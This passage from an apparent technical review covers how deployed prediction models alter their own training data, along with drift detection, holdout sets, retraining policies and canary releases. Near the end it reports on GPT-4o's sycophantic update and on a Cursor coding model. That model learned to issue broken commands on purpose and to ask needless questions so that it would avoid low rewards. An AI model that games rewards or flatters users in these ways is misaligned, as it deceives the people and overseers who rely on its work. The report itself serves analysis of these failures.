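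A further simulation covered a million patients and 100 doctors who trusted the alerts to varying degrees. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, the measured sensitivity was about 40% too low and the measured precision about 65% too low. The errors in the hospital example are similar, at 42% and 60%. All these figures depend on how effective the simulated treatment was, so they show that the distortion can be large but don't measure it in any given hospital.

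### Scotland's emergency-admission score

The clearest deployed case is SPARRA, a score that estimates each person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Scotland's public health agency calculates it every month for about 80% of residents, according to the Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*. Family doctors can look up their patients' scores and arrange extra care for those at high risk.

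The third version came into use in 2012–13. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes a fourth version, trained on the records of 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018. During those years, doctors could see and act on the third version's scores. If they gave closer follow-up to people with a certain risk factor, and the follow-up worked, that factor would look harmless in the new training data. The fourth version would then underestimate those people's risk, and their doctors might withdraw the care that had kept them well.

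Nobody knows how large this effect is. Almost every family doctor in the country had access to the old score, so no group of patients shows what would have happened without it. The new version is clearly better at the task it was trained for. Among the 50,000 people it ranked highest, about 4,000 more later had an emergency admission or died than among the old version's top 50,000. But the old score may have altered the outcomes used in this comparison too.

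Liley and colleagues propose to show doctors whichever of the two scores is higher. If the old score is 50% and the new one is 20%, the doctor sees 50% and the care continues, which would also stop the alternation in the hospital example. Showing the higher score slightly reduces accuracy in both ranking and calibration.

This rule is a sensible safeguard for one update, but it can't correct a score that is too high. At the second hospital, where safer surgery really had lowered the risk to 20%, taking the higher score would leave the model permanently overstating the risk. Applying the rule at every retraining would give each patient the highest score from any version so far, so predictions could never fall.

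SPARRA also offers some evidence for retraining less often. The agency used the third version for about ten years without refitting it. When the researchers trained a model with a cut-off date in May 2014 and gave it fresh patient data at five dates between 2015 and 2017, its accuracy did not fall significantly. Each person's score did need frequent updating, because people's health changes faster than the relation between health records and admissions.

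### A harmful model that keeps looking accurate

A bad model can also look good, which is more dangerous than a good model looking bad because no alarm goes off. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer, because the side effects are a heavy burden for people who may soon die. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre stops treating them, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

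Suppose, using invented numbers, that the centre has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. Of those with slow tumours, 70 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumours, 50 survive with it and 30 without. If the centre has been giving everyone radiotherapy and stops giving it to patients with fast tumours, the monitor would show 20 more deaths within six months and a rise in the model's AUC from 0.60 to 0.70. The AUC rises because withholding radiotherapy widens the survival gap between the groups that the model was built to tell apart.

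*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which retraining would entrench a hospital's policy. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of failing lungs, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get the machine, and they die. The retrained model then predicts a 0% chance for such patients. If ECMO meanwhile improves enough to save many of them, the hospital won't be able to tell from its own data.

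A change in AUC therefore can't be interpreted without knowing whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyze a simple setting in which the model divides patients into two groups, the mix of patients stays the same, and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Only one group's treatment changes, so a higher AUC means that this group's outcomes have moved further from the other group's.

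| Whom the hospital treats under the model | Whom it treated before | If AUC rises, the model was | If AUC falls, the model was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to do badly | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to do badly | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

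The radiotherapy centre is in the top row. The hospital with the complication alerts is in the bottom row, where its fall in AUC from 0.74 to 0.61 correctly indicates a benefit. Few real hospitals treated everyone or no one before they had a model, so the table is better as a warning than as a test. Its designers recommend it only for checking afterwards whether a model used without proper evaluation did harm.

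Calibration is no safer as a measure of success. They also proved that if a model is calibrated on past data and is still calibrated once doctors act on it, it has made no difference to outcomes. Doctors either kept treatment the same or changed it only for patients whom it doesn't affect. An approval rule that requires a clinical model's predictions to keep matching outcomes therefore selects for models that don't help anyone.

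### Adding back the events that treatment prevented

Ansari and colleagues propose to correct the accuracy measures by estimating how many events the model prevented. That number is the extra treatments the model prompted, multiplied by the events each treatment prevents on average. At the first hospital, it is 100 × 0.3 = 30. Adding these events back among the flagged patients gives:

- precision = (20 + 30) / 100 = 50%
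- sensitivity = (20 + 30) / (65 + 30) = 53%

Both figures match those from before the doctors saw the alerts, so the model is as good as it was. At the second hospital, the doctors ignored the alerts, so there are no prevented events to add back, precision stays at 20%, and the drift is real. If doctors already gave some patients the treatment before the model arrived, the calculation uses the difference between the events the treatment prevents now and those it prevented then.

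In the simulations of four increasingly difficult settings, the corrected sensitivity, specificity and precision stayed close to their true values. In the hardest setting, doctors were also treating more patients because of another innovation, such as a new blood test. The estimates varied most at high alert thresholds, where few patients are flagged.

The correction assumes that the outcome is a yes or no, that each patient gets one prediction, and that the model influences doctors only through its alerts. The last assumption fails if doctors can also see the underlying score, or if they worry less about patients who have no alert. Most importantly, the hospital must know how well the treatment works for the patients who receive it. If the hospital estimates this effect from its own records, doctors' reasons for treating some patients and not others can distort the estimate, and no test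 on the data can rule out this distortion.

An error in the estimated effect carries over to the corrected precision in proportion to the number of extra treatments per alert. The first hospital gives one extra treatment per alert. If it believed that the treatment prevented 20 events per 100 patients instead of 30, it would calculate a precision of 40%. In a full intensive-care unit, a model can change who gets a bed but not how many people get one. There are almost no extra treatments, so the error nearly cancels out, provided the error was the same before the model arrived.

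The treatment's effect also has to stay constant. A third hospital might treat all 100 flagged patients with an antibiotic that no longer works because the bacteria have become resistant, while safer surgery has lowered those patients' risk to 20%. The correction would still add back 30 events that the drug didn't prevent and give a precision of 50%, when the model's true precision is now 20%. Ansari and colleagues argue that treatment effects often change little and that a hospital can check them with ordinary monitoring, which is plausible for aspirin but less so for antibiotics.

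Correcting the measures doesn't correct the training data. For retraining, the corresponding approach is prediction under intervention, in which a model estimates each patient's risk with and without a given treatment. For a flagged patient at the first hospital, the model would estimate a risk of 20% with the treatment and 50% without. Balcarcel and colleagues favour this approach but say it ideally needs data from randomised trials, and otherwise depends on the same untestable assumption about doctors' reasons.

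Adding "the patient was treated" to an ordinary model's inputs can make the problem worse. Doctors treat the sickest patients, so the model may learn to associate treatment with higher risk. It then raises the predicted risk of the patients whose outcomes the treatment has improved.

### Alternating predictions to see what follows them

Another approach is to change the predictions on a fixed timetable and see whether the data follow. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, built a detector called CheckerBoard on this principle. It could run at a lender as follows:

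1. The software sets the model aside and predicts that every applicant with an income below some level will repay and every applicant above it will default.
2. After 1,000 applications, it swaps the two predictions, and it keeps swapping them every 1,000 applications.
3. Within each period, it compares the first 100 applications with the last 100, to see whether the kinds of applicant that received a given prediction became more or less common.
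4. After 100,000 applications, a statistical test checks whether these changes depended on the predictions.

If approvals attract similar applicants, the favoured group should grow during each period, and whenever the predictions switch to favouring another group, that group should start to grow instead. A recession may also change the mix of applicants, but there is no reason to expect those changes to coincide with the switches in the predictions.

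The table shows how often the detector reported model-caused drift in two sets of simulations, with 50 runs for each figure. Strength is how much one prediction changes the weight of similar cases in the next draw. Weights start between 0 and 1.

| Strength of the feedback | Detection rate, self-defeating feedback | Detection rate, feedback in only one of two classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
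| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

The first row contains false alarms. The test was set to allow a false-alarm rate of about 1%, but the actual rate ranged from 0% to 20% across the experiments. The detector flagged very weak feedback no more often than it raised an alarm when there was no feedback. It worked well under most outside drift, but missed much of the feedback when sudden changes came more often than the swaps. It could also give the wrong result if a slow shift happened to move cases from one group to the other during a period.

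Gower-Winter and colleagues found no real data set with known model-caused drift, so they added artificial feedback to three existing ones. On loan and water-quality records, the detector found all but the weakest feedback almost every time. On credit-card transactions, of which 0.172% were fraudulent, it found no feedback at any strength. Many outcomes that hospitals want to predict are also rare, so the detector may miss feedback there too.

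An ordinary drift detector that monitors the incoming cases found the drift, even at strengths that CheckerBoard missed, but couldn't identify its cause. Another, which monitors the model's error rate, found no drift in any run, because the feedback tended to make the model's predictions come true.

When CheckerBoard handled only part of the cases and a working model handled the rest, detection became less reliable once the model's share reached a quarter. The model soon pushed the data to a stable state, leaving no further drift to detect. CheckerBoard may therefore detect a feedback loop while the data are still changing, but it will probably miss one that is already entrenched.

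The method would probably also miss the drift in the hospital example, because it looks for changes that build up over a period. The treatment alters each patient's own outcome, as much for the first 100 patients after a swap as for the last 100. A more basic problem in medicine is that the method has to make deliberately wrong predictions, so doctors would get alerts about healthy patients and none about some very sick ones. Gower-Winter and colleagues accept that it is unsuitable where such errors would be unethical.

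### Learning from patients nobody treated

Some patients go untreated anyway, and their outcomes are unaltered. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, studied when a hospital can monitor a model on these patients alone. They are an unusual group, since doctors mostly leave low-risk patients untreated, so overall measures such as AUC are misleading. The hospital should instead compare patients with the same predicted risk over time. This gives valid results if either of two conditions holds:

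- Among patients with the same prediction and the same recorded characteristics, doctors' decisions to treat are unrelated to how the patients would have fared without treatment.
- Doctors use private knowledge, so untreated patients are safer than they look on paper, but the difference stays the same over time.

Under the second condition, suppose that untreated patients with a predicted risk of 50% have complications 40% of the time, because doctors pick out the worst cases for treatment. If that rate later falls to 10%, the fall can reveal outside drift, because the ten-point difference cancels out when two dates are compared. But a model trained on these untreated patients would learn 40% for patients whose average risk is 50%, so their data is not safe for retraining.

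The method also fails when doctors trust the model too much. At the first hospital, they treat all 100 flagged patients, which leaves no untreated ones to compare. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, excessive trust caused a milder form of this problem by delaying the discovery that a model had deteriorated.

### Holdout sets and how large they should be

A hospital can avoid these assumptions with a holdout set, a randomly chosen group of patients for whom it calculates no score. Doctors give these patients the best care they can without one, and the next model is trained only on their data. Like the original model, it then predicts risk under ordinary care. Liley and colleagues suggested the idea in their 2020 paper on model updating, and *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) developed it.

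The total cost for *N* patients, of whom *n* are held out, has two parts:

total cost = *n* × (cost per patient without a score) + (*N* − *n*) × (cost per patient with a score trained on *n* patients)

Adding a patient to the holdout set denies that patient the benefit of a score but makes the score slightly more accurate for all the others. The set is the best size when the loss to one more patient equals the total gain to the others. If the model's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the size of the holdout set, the best *n* grows with the square root of the total number of patients, *N*. A health service with four times as many patients then needs a holdout set only twice as large, so the share of patients without a score falls by half.

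The team applied this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin helps to prevent. They assumed 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new model every five years, or 400,000 pregnancies per model. The best holdout set had 10,271 women, about 2.6% of the total (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), with 8,172 expected cases over the five years. A second method, which assumes less about how accuracy improves with more data, gave 13,313 women and 8,164 cases. The exact size evidently matters little near the optimum. The researchers advise erring on the large side, because the expected number of cases rises faster when the set is too small than when it is too large. They had no access to the original patient data, so the accuracy estimates come from synthetic records.

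They also compared using a holdout set with leaving the model unchanged and with retraining it on everyone. In their analysis, the harm from inaccurate scores under either alternative grows at least in proportion to the population. With a holdout set, and with updates that become more frequent as the population grows, the harm grows only in proportion to the population raised to the power 2/3. A population 1,000 times as large would then have about 100 times the harm, instead of at least 1,000 times.

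The proof assumes that risk keeps drifting, that more accurate scores prevent more harm, and that nobody can work out from treatment records what the risk would be without treatment. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues concede that other methods may have smaller drawbacks where the last assumption fails. They therefore disagree with Ansari and colleagues mostly about whether a hospital can know what effect its treatments have.

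The model can also influence decisions about patients in the holdout set, because doctors who see scores for most of their patients may learn what the model looks for and apply it to the rest. Assigning whole wards or teams to work without the model reduces this influence.

### The price of a holdout set, and who pays it

To estimate a 50% complication rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the first hospital needs to withhold alerts for about 385 flagged patients (1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05²). About 193 of them would have complications, compared with 77 if their doctors had received the alerts, so the measurement would lead to about 115 preventable complications. Including unflagged patients would add none, because their doctors get no alerts anyway.

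Whether the holdout set is worthwhile depends on what the hospital would do otherwise. Retraining on altered outcomes causes 30 extra complications in every second round of 1,000 patients, so compared with that, the holdout set would prevent as many complications as it causes after about eight rounds. If the hospital would instead leave the model alone, and nothing outside the hospital has changed, there are no extra complications for the holdout set to prevent.

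Ansari and colleagues object to withholding a model's output at all. Once doctors routinely use a tool, it becomes part of the standard of care, and patients without it may be at risk or get less than their fair share of attention. The objection gets stronger as the model gets better, because withholding a more useful alert does more harm.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without a holdout set, a hospital's scores drift or become biased and every patient gets worse predictions, whereas a holdout set confines the harm to a small group. They accept that this argument fails where leaving even one patient without a score is unacceptable, and say that such a hospital must tolerate a worse model. They find holdout sets easiest to defend where the condition isn't life-threatening and ordinary care already catches most cases, as with tooth decay.

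This is a good answer for patients as a group, but a patient with a 50% risk could reasonably reject it, because any harm would fall on that patient while later patients benefit. Clinical trials impose similar risks, but usually with the participants' consent and while doctors are still unsure which treatment is better. Here, the hospital would be withholding an alert it has good reason to think useful.

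The hospital can do much less harm by asking an easier question. To choose between the explanations at the start of this section, it only needs to know whether the flagged patients' risk without an alert is nearer 50% or 20%, not the rate to within 5 points. Thirty flagged patients are enough for this. If the risk is still 50%, there is only about a 5% chance of seeing ten complications or fewer, and if it has fallen to 20%, there is about a 3% chance of seeing eleven or more. The test would lead to about nine preventable complications if the risk is still 50%, and fewer if safer surgery has lowered it. Thirty patients are far too few to train a new model on, but the hospital may find that it doesn't need one.

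## Deciding when to retrain, raise an alert or roll back

A hospital can run a test like that only after somebody suspects a problem. In an automated remediation loop, the first sign of a problem usually comes from a drift detector, a statistical rule that monitors a stream of numbers and raises an alert when they change by more than chance would explain.

### How a stream of errors becomes a trigger

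Most detectors track the model's errors. Each time an outcome arrives, the detector compares it with the prediction and records 0 if the model was right or 1 if it was wrong. The simplest detector averages the last few hundred records and raises a flag when the average passes a fixed threshold. A popular alternative, ADWIN, splits its recent records into an older and a newer part and raises a flag if their error rates differ by more than a limit, which depends on the number of records and the tolerated rate of false alarms.

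The calibrated settings in *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) show how noise can defeat both the threshold detector and ADWIN. The model was wrong 23.8% of the time before any drift, and the threshold detector raised a flag when the error rate over 200 predictions passed 27%. Even without drift, chance would push the error rate above that threshold about one time in eight. ADWIN can instead miss a slow rise in errors for a long time, because at the study's setting the standard formula requires the error rates of two groups of 250 records to differ by at least 17 percentage points. Rare outcomes also cause problems. On card transactions of which 3.5% were fraudulent, ADWIN used up its whole retraining budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations.

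Late labels make any error detector slow. If a lender waits a year to learn whether borrowers repay, its detector measures how well the model worked a year ago. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this delay with software that calculates accuracy only up to the newest record with a known outcome, but checks the inputs of every record as it arrives.

Those input checks matter because corrupted data can look like drift. If a software fault converts incomes from dollars to cents, errors will rise as they would in a recession, even though the relation between income and repayment hasn't changed. Retraining would fit the model to the fault, as with the scrambled sensor in the self-healing framework. Errors can also rise because doctors acted on a model's warnings, and input checks won't detect that.

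### Schedules, detectors and costs

A team can also ignore detectors and retrain on a fixed schedule. Dasari compared the two approaches in 3,933 simulated runs, using synthetic data, network-intrusion records and LendingClub loans. Each run allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and the old model stayed in service until its replacement was ready. The table gives average accuracy on the synthetic data after drift began, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

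| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Scheduled retraining did better than the detectors on the kinds of drift they are meant to catch. With the fastest pipeline, the threshold detector retrained 11.7 times on average before the drift and never afterwards, because it had used up its budget on noise. A slower pipeline raised its accuracy after abrupt drift from 49.3% to 71.7%, because no retraining could start while another was under way, which left some of the budget for later. ADWIN retrained too little under gradual drift, using only 30% of its budget.

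If a retraining takes 520 steps and the schedule calls for one every 500, the software skips every second one, so only 10 of the 20 budgeted retrainings take place.

The setup favoured the schedule somewhat. A hard cap on retraining makes false alarms much more harmful, and the drift always began halfway through, when a schedule still had about half its budget. But labels arrived immediately, and Dasari expects delays would have hurt the detectors further. The detectors' lead under recurring drift was too small to be statistically reliable.

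The choice of retraining policy stopped mattering when the model also learned a little from every new record. On the loan data, such a model was right 71.5% of the time with no full retraining and 70.2% with scheduled retraining. Dasari recommends this kind of learning wherever feasible. A lender using it, though, would put a slightly different model into service after every outcome, without testing or approving it first. The study's borrowers also could not react to any of these changes in the model.

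Some policies retrain a model only when the expected gain justifies the resources needed. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (Valli V and Ji, 2026) describes software trained to make this choice for a model that predicts late flights. The training rewarded increases in the model's F1 score and penalized each update and the computing time used. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted delays that happened with the share of actual delays that the model predicted. The software updated the model in 1.6% of the periods and achieved an F1 of 0.207, compared with 9.9% and 0.172 for a fixed schedule.

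The model was still hardly better than guessing. Averaged over late and punctual flights, it was right 50.6% of the time. About 17.5% of flights were late, so predicting a delay for every flight would have given an F1 of about 0.30. A more useful finding is that whoever defines the reward in effect also sets the retraining schedule. When the software was rewarded for accuracy instead of F1, it made 169 updates instead of 8, and F1 was lower.

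### Three gates before retraining

Sadeghian and colleagues give the software more choices than retraining or waiting. Their framework, Retrain-Alert-Rollback, allows a retraining only if three conditions hold together:

1. **Drift.** A detector has raised a flag and estimated when the change began.
2. **Labels.** Outcomes are known for at least 70% of the records in the training window, which starts at the estimated change.
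3. **Damage.** The model's accuracy has fallen by at least 5 percentage points. The software takes the earlier accuracy from a period that ends 200 records before the estimated change, because detectors react late and the records just before a flag may already be affected.

If a detector raises a flag but labels are scarce or the damage is small, the software alerts a person, keeps the current model and monitors more closely. It also sends an alert when accuracy slips or the inputs look odd but the detector hasn't raised a flag. After an alert, it can retrain the model once enough labels arrive.

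### A two-stage canary and two kinds of hold

A retrained model then goes through a canary release, in which it handles a small share of cases before full deployment. In the first stage, it handles 20% of cases until 300 of them have known outcomes. In the second, it handles every case until 600 outcomes are known, while the software records what the old model would have predicted.

The software rolls back to the old model if the new one is more than 3 points less accurate, if it does worse than always predicting the most common outcome, or if the inputs look corrupted. Otherwise, it keeps the new model only if that model also passes a final test on the cases where exactly one of the two models was right. If there are 100 such cases, the new model must be right in at least 55.

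Rolling back whenever the new and old models disagree a lot turned out to be harmful, even though the check needs no labels. If the meaning of the outcomes has reversed, a correct new model will disagree with the outdated one on almost every case, so this rule would roll it back.

What happens after a rollback depends on its cause:

- **Corrupted data.** The software blocks retraining for up to 5,000 records, with no exceptions, but lifts the block once 200 clean records have arrived in a row.
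- **Poor quality.** The software blocks retraining for 1,500 records. It can lift the block early if accuracy collapses while the inputs are clean and labels are plentiful.

A single waiting period would have to last longer than a data fault, so the software might take no action during a real change that came soon after the fault ended.

These precautions take time. If outcomes arrive 800 records late, the earliest retraining comes about 2,690 records after the change, and the two canary stages take another 3,700. A lender that handles 100 applications a day would need about nine weeks to get from the change to the end of the canary stages.

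### Thirteen streams and six other policies

Sadeghian and colleagues tested the framework on eight real data streams, including electricity prices, forest cover and flight delays, and on five made by adding drift or corruption to real ones. They compared it with six simpler policies: never responding, retraining on a schedule, retraining whenever a detector raises a flag, sending alerts only, adding a canary to detector-triggered retraining, and retraining only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty for retraining. Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus the penalties for its actions, with one wrong prediction as the unit of penalty.

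The results contradicted the prediction that the framework would never be meaningfully worse than the simpler policies. When one retraining counted as much as one wrong prediction, scheduled retraining beat the framework on 12 of the 13 streams. The framework clearly beat detector-triggered retraining on only three.

It did better when retraining was expensive. When one retraining cost as much as 100 wrong predictions, it beat detector-triggered retraining on five streams. On four streams, there was a range of retraining costs in which it beat scheduled retraining, detector-triggered retraining and never retraining. For forest cover, the range ran from 146 to 1,706 wrong predictions per retraining. Below that range, a less cautious policy did better, and above it, never retraining was best. A bank can compare itself with these ranges by dividing the cost of a retraining by the cost of a wrong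 prediction. If a retraining costs $50,000 including approval and a wrong prediction costs $3,000, the ratio is about 17, which is below all four ranges.

The framework also needs enough time between changes. It performed well on a real stream of insect-sensor data whose documented changes were at least 25,497 records apart. When change was continuous or came faster than the framework could respond, it performed worse than detector-triggered retraining or about the same.

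The framework's clearest advantage was that it retrained less often before the added drift or corruption began. On the five streams with such a change, it did so one eighth to one third as often as detector-triggered retraining. With an abrupt change, for example, it retrained twice beforehand, compared with 17 times for detector-triggered retraining. Some of those 17 retrainings may have been justified, because the underlying real data were also drifting. On four of these five streams, the framework also scored lower at low cost than the policy that retrained more freely.

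### Does the canary earn its keep?

When retraining took few resources, removing the canary raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams, lowered it on one and left one unchanged. On the forest-cover data, removing it raised the score by 14,242 points over 581,012 records, or about 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, because the canary had blocked many new models that would have been improvements. The framework can roll back only during a canary, so this test removed rollback as well.

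This is good evidence that a canary has greater drawbacks than engineers tend to assume, but weaker evidence for doing without one. The score treats all wrong predictions alike, and a bad model in these tests did no harm beyond its own errors, which ended as soon as another model replaced it. A lender's bad model, by contrast, leaves borrowers in debt, and the next training set includes their defaults but not the people the model refused.

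The rollback was meant mainly for corrupted data, but it didn't work well there either. When the researchers added a subtle fault that the input checks almost never caught, the framework rolled back in 22 of 30 runs but still scored about 25,800 points below detector-triggered retraining. This was partly because it trained its new models on fewer labelled records.

The separate holds made no difference in the planned test because an unrelated rollback came first and disrupted the timing. The team then built a stream in which a real change followed soon after a data fault. In all 30 runs, a single waiting period blocked retraining throughout the change, while the separate holds allowed it. Accuracy was 67.0% with the separate holds and 62.5% with the single waiting period. The stream was designed to produce this outcome, so it shows that separate holds can help but not how often they would.

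### Keeping the model and asking people more often

A team can also respond to drift by keeping the model unchanged and letting it decide fewer cases. Brom (2026) tested this in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* with a language model that sorts written requests. The model decided a case only when its confidence exceeded a threshold and sent the rest to a person. The goal was 95% accuracy on the cases it decided.

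Brom's automated loop retrained the model when an audit of those cases made it at least 99% probable that accuracy had fallen below the goal. When requests switched from Portuguese to English, which this model handled equally well, the loop had the lowest average cost of nine policies because it didn't retrain needlessly. But when new topics appeared, it took a median of 1,924 requests to retrain for the first time, because the audit supplied only about 25 cases in every 500. Accuracy was below 95% in 86% of the periods after that change.

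The cheapest policy for this harmful change never retrained the model but recalculated the confidence threshold every 500 requests. Accuracy was below the goal in 37% of periods, and people had to label 302 of every 1,000 requests, compared with 110 under the loop. Brom had planned to compare the loop with scheduled retraining, so this policy's strong result is exploratory. Brom concludes that damage on this scale needs a human decision about the model, which seems right given how often even the best policy missed the goal.

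### Recorded data do not react

In all these comparisons, the next record was the same whatever the software had just done, so the tests can't show drift caused by the model. Valli V and Ji acknowledge that their replay leaves out the effects of live use, and Sadeghian and colleagues call their canary a proxy for real traffic.

A replay can be badly misleading, as the imaginary school shows. If the recording covers a year in which everyone got help and graduated, a model that predicts a graduation chance of 1 for every student is right about all of them in the replay but wrong about all of them once deployed.

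A live test, such as an A/B test that assigns users to models at random, lets people react to the models, but its results can be hard to interpret. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example of two models that draft emails. Both succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the new model succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the old one on only 30%. The new model's first drafts are so good that 80 of its 100 users move on to a difficult request, compared with 10 of the old model's users. Because the new model handles more difficult requests, its success rate over the two rounds is lower, at 81% compared with 87% for the old model.

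The new model would score higher on a replay of identical requests, but the old one scores higher in the live test. Both measurements are correct, but the live test also reflects changes in what users ask for. Software that promoted whichever model had the higher live success rate would keep the worse one, so Li recommends reporting results by type of task. Li also proves that the two methods must agree on the better model when the gap between the models on identical requests is large compared with the change in what users ask for.

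### What a small canary can miss

A small canary may also miss effects that appear only at full scale, because some feedback works through things that everyone shares, such as roads, prices or the pool of applicants. This is an inference, since none of these studies tested it.

Suppose a navigation service guides 1,000 drivers an hour. The main road takes 20 minutes, and a side road takes 10 minutes plus one more for every 25 cars. A new model sends its drivers down the side road. In a canary test with 5% of drivers, 50 cars take the side road and arrive in 12 minutes, so the software rolls the model out to everyone. All 1,000 cars then take the side road and need 50 minutes.

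The canary drivers really did save eight minutes, so better statistics on them wouldn't help. The warning sign is a slight slowdown for everyone on the side road, only a twentieth as large as it would be at full scale. Detecting it against the same noise takes about 400 times as many observations as detecting the full-scale effect. Giving the new model to all the drivers in one town would be more informative. Like any short trial, a short canary also misses slow responses.

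Canaries are better suited to effects that fall only on the person scored, provided that the team compares outcomes rather than accuracy. At the first hospital in the previous section, a retrained model that stopped flagging high-risk patients would raise complications among them from 20 to 50 per 100. But if the software scored each model on its own patients, the share of correct yes-or-no predictions for this group would also rise, from 20% to 50%, and an automated canary might therefore promote the retrained model.

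### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, days after releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The company trains such updates with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, although each change had looked beneficial by itself. It did not isolate how much the clicks contributed, but said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

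The update did well on fixed sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured flattery. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable results over the testers' doubts and released the update.

The A/B test was probably a poor check for this fault, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the new reward had trained the model to win thumbs-up clicks. A model that had learned to please people would score well on both the reward and the test.

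The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The response was fast, but a rollback restores only the model. Clicks users made in response to the faulty version remain in the logs, and a company that later trains on them will learn from the fault unless it has marked which version each click was about.

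OpenAI then changed its release process. It said that testers' concerns about behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It added tests for flattery, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to have volunteers try some models before release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

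People overruled the testers and decided to release, so this wasn't a fully automated loop. A loop that promoted models on test results alone would have made the same choice, without any testers to object.

### Models updated from users' reactions

Some developers now run this kind of training continually. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of Meta's models for chatting with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Eight came after the public launch in July 2024, and each of these was trained partly on conversations with earlier versions. In seven-day A/B tests, seven of the eight increased use of the characters, by up to 19.4% on one measure.

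The team found users' reactions noisy even after heavy filtering, so it made trained annotators' preferences the main reward. Of the reactions it tried, it kept only thumbs-up clicks and whether the user continued the conversation, and used them to select training examples. The annotators give the loop a source of judgement partly independent of what users click on. But they also ranked responses by how engaging they were, and engagement was the goal throughout. The A/B tests show that Meta reached that goal, but not whether users were better off.

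Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates much faster. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (dated March 2026 by Daily Dose of DS) that the company can release a new version of its coding model every five hours. The software collects users' reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model and runs a set of tests before release. In A/B tests, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

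The model also found two ways to earn reward without doing better work:

- **Broken commands.** The training software discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command. The model learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, and so avoided a bad score. The team fixed this by counting broken commands as failures.
- **Unnecessary questions.** The model earned no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The team noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

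Both are forms of the selective-labels problem, because the model's behaviour determined which failures were recorded. A rising score can hide this, so it helps to track the number of attempts too. An earlier model from Cursor, which suggests code as the user types, had a 28% higher acceptance rate than its predecessor but made 21% fewer suggestions. Users therefore accepted about 1% more suggestions in total, so the higher rate didn't come just from making fewer useful suggestions.

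Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch in live training, because real users trying to get work done will notice it. That is plausible for code that doesn't run, but less so for flattery, which many of ChatGPT's users rewarded. It is also less plausible for code with a security hole that nobody finds for months, because most of Cursor's feedback arrives within an hour.

A fault found late also does more damage when the loop retrains quickly. OpenAI took about two days after its release to recognise the fault. A loop that updates every five hours could release nine more versions in that time, each trained on people's reactions to the one before.

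## Correcting bias without creating a new one

The loops in the previous section retrained models to make them more accurate or more pleasing to users. A loop can also make a model treat groups of people more equally. Bias remediation means changing the data, training or decision thresholds to reduce a measured disparity between groups.

### Where to correct and what to measure

Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, use a standard classification of corrections by whether they act before, during or after training. At a bank, they would work like this:

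- **Data weights.** The software counts some training records more heavily than others. Suppose 30 of 100 borrowers in one group defaulted and 10 of 100 in another. If each default counts as two-thirds of a record in the first group and as two records in the second, and the repayments are scaled to match, both groups appear to default 20% of the time.
- **Training objective.** The software adds a penalty for the gap between the groups to the loss function, so that training gives up some accuracy to make the gap smaller.
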